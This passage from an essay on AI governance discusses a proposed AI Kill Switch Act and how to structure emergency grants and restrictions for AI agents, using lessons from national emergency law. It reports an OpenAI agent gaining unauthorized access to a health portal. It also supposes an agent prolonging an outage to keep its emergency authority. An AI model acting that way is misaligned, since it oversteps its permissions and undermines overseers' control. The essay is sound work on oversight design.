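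The United States has no equivalent federal law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to stop an AI system from producing output, cut off individual users, and shut the system down completely. It would apply to systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them.

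The bill does not require companies to look for incidents, and its reporting period starts only when a company becomes aware of one, which gives companies an incentive to monitor less. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian health-services portal on June 18, 2026, but Mediafax reports that the company identified the incident only on August 11. Even a stop that takes 35 seconds cannot help during those 54 days if nobody knows it is needed. If the bill had been law and had covered this incident, the 15-day reporting period would have started in August.

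A legal duty to detect crises is harder to write. A fixed detection rate would not account for how much harm false alarms do in each setting, and a duty to catch every crisis would encourage companies to pause their agents constantly. A more practical law could require companies to measure how much of their agents' activity they monitor, test the monitors with planted incidents, and report how long they take to decide what to do about alarms.

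As of November 26, 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take their seats. Otherwise it lapses in January and he will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for several AI measures, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

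### Separate roles for declaring, using and ending

Whoever uses an emergency power benefits from having it, so someone else should decide when it starts and ends. The server agent has the same reason to prolong an outage as to declare one, and if it could decide when the outage was over, it might keep its emergency authority until it finished its task.

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The president also declares the emergency and uses its powers, and an end date can fail when one office holds all three roles. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades.

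The person who declared a crisis may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide that an incident had occurred and order a company to act. The company would have 48 hours to ask the same secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a company that lost would have to go to court.

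Restrictions create pressure to lift them, because the people who rely on the agent want it back. OpenAI pages its research teams along with its safety and security teams. The researchers know best what a run was supposed to do, but they also lose work if it stops. Their explanation should count as evidence, and someone without a stake in the run should make the final decision.

The company could divide the roles for the server agent like this:

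| Role | Emergency grant | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Declares the crisis | The engineer on duty, using evidence that the agent can't influence | A detector or the engineer on duty |
| Uses the authority or enforces the limit | The server agent, through a broker | The enforcement point |
| Ends the change | An expiry time, or any engineer before then | A second person who doesn't depend on the agent's work |

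A small company may have only one engineer awake at 3 a.m. A grant can still end at its expiry time without a second person, and lifting a restriction can usually wait until one is available in the morning. If lifting it can't wait, the engineer could restore the agent to Supervised and leave the return to Normal to a colleague.

### Ackerman's growing majorities

Constitutional lawyers have studied how to end emergency powers that the people using them want to keep. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that a government could declare an emergency after a terrorist attack and act without the legislature's approval for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. After that, each two-month extension would need a majority of 60% the first time, 70% the second time, and 80% from then on.

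The powers lapse unless enough members vote to keep them, so nobody has to organize a repeal while the public is still afraid. In a chamber of 100 members, 41 could end the emergency when renewal requires 60% of the vote, and 21 could end it when renewal requires 80%. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold the majority on the committees that oversee the emergency.

The company could apply the same idea to an emergency grant. One engineer could approve the first hour, two the second, and three any later hour. The grant would end if too few engineers had enough confidence in it to approve another hour.

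A legislature can summon its members over several days, but an engineer who doesn't answer at 4 a.m. is probably asleep. If a grant needed approval from three particular engineers, it would often lapse even though everyone would have supported it. The company could avoid this by asking a larger group and accepting any three approvals.

Large majorities are also stronger evidence of a crisis when the voters judge independently. Legislators represent different parties and places, while three engineers reading the same faulty dashboard may all approve for the same bad reason. Each approver should therefore check a different source.

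The comparison fails completely for restrictions. Ackerman's rule returns power to citizens, who have a right to the liberty they normally enjoy. An agent has no right to its permissions, and if a restriction lapsed for lack of votes, a hijacked agent would regain its authority. A deadline on a restriction should therefore require a review. If nobody does the review, the agent stays restricted and the overdue review goes to a more senior manager.
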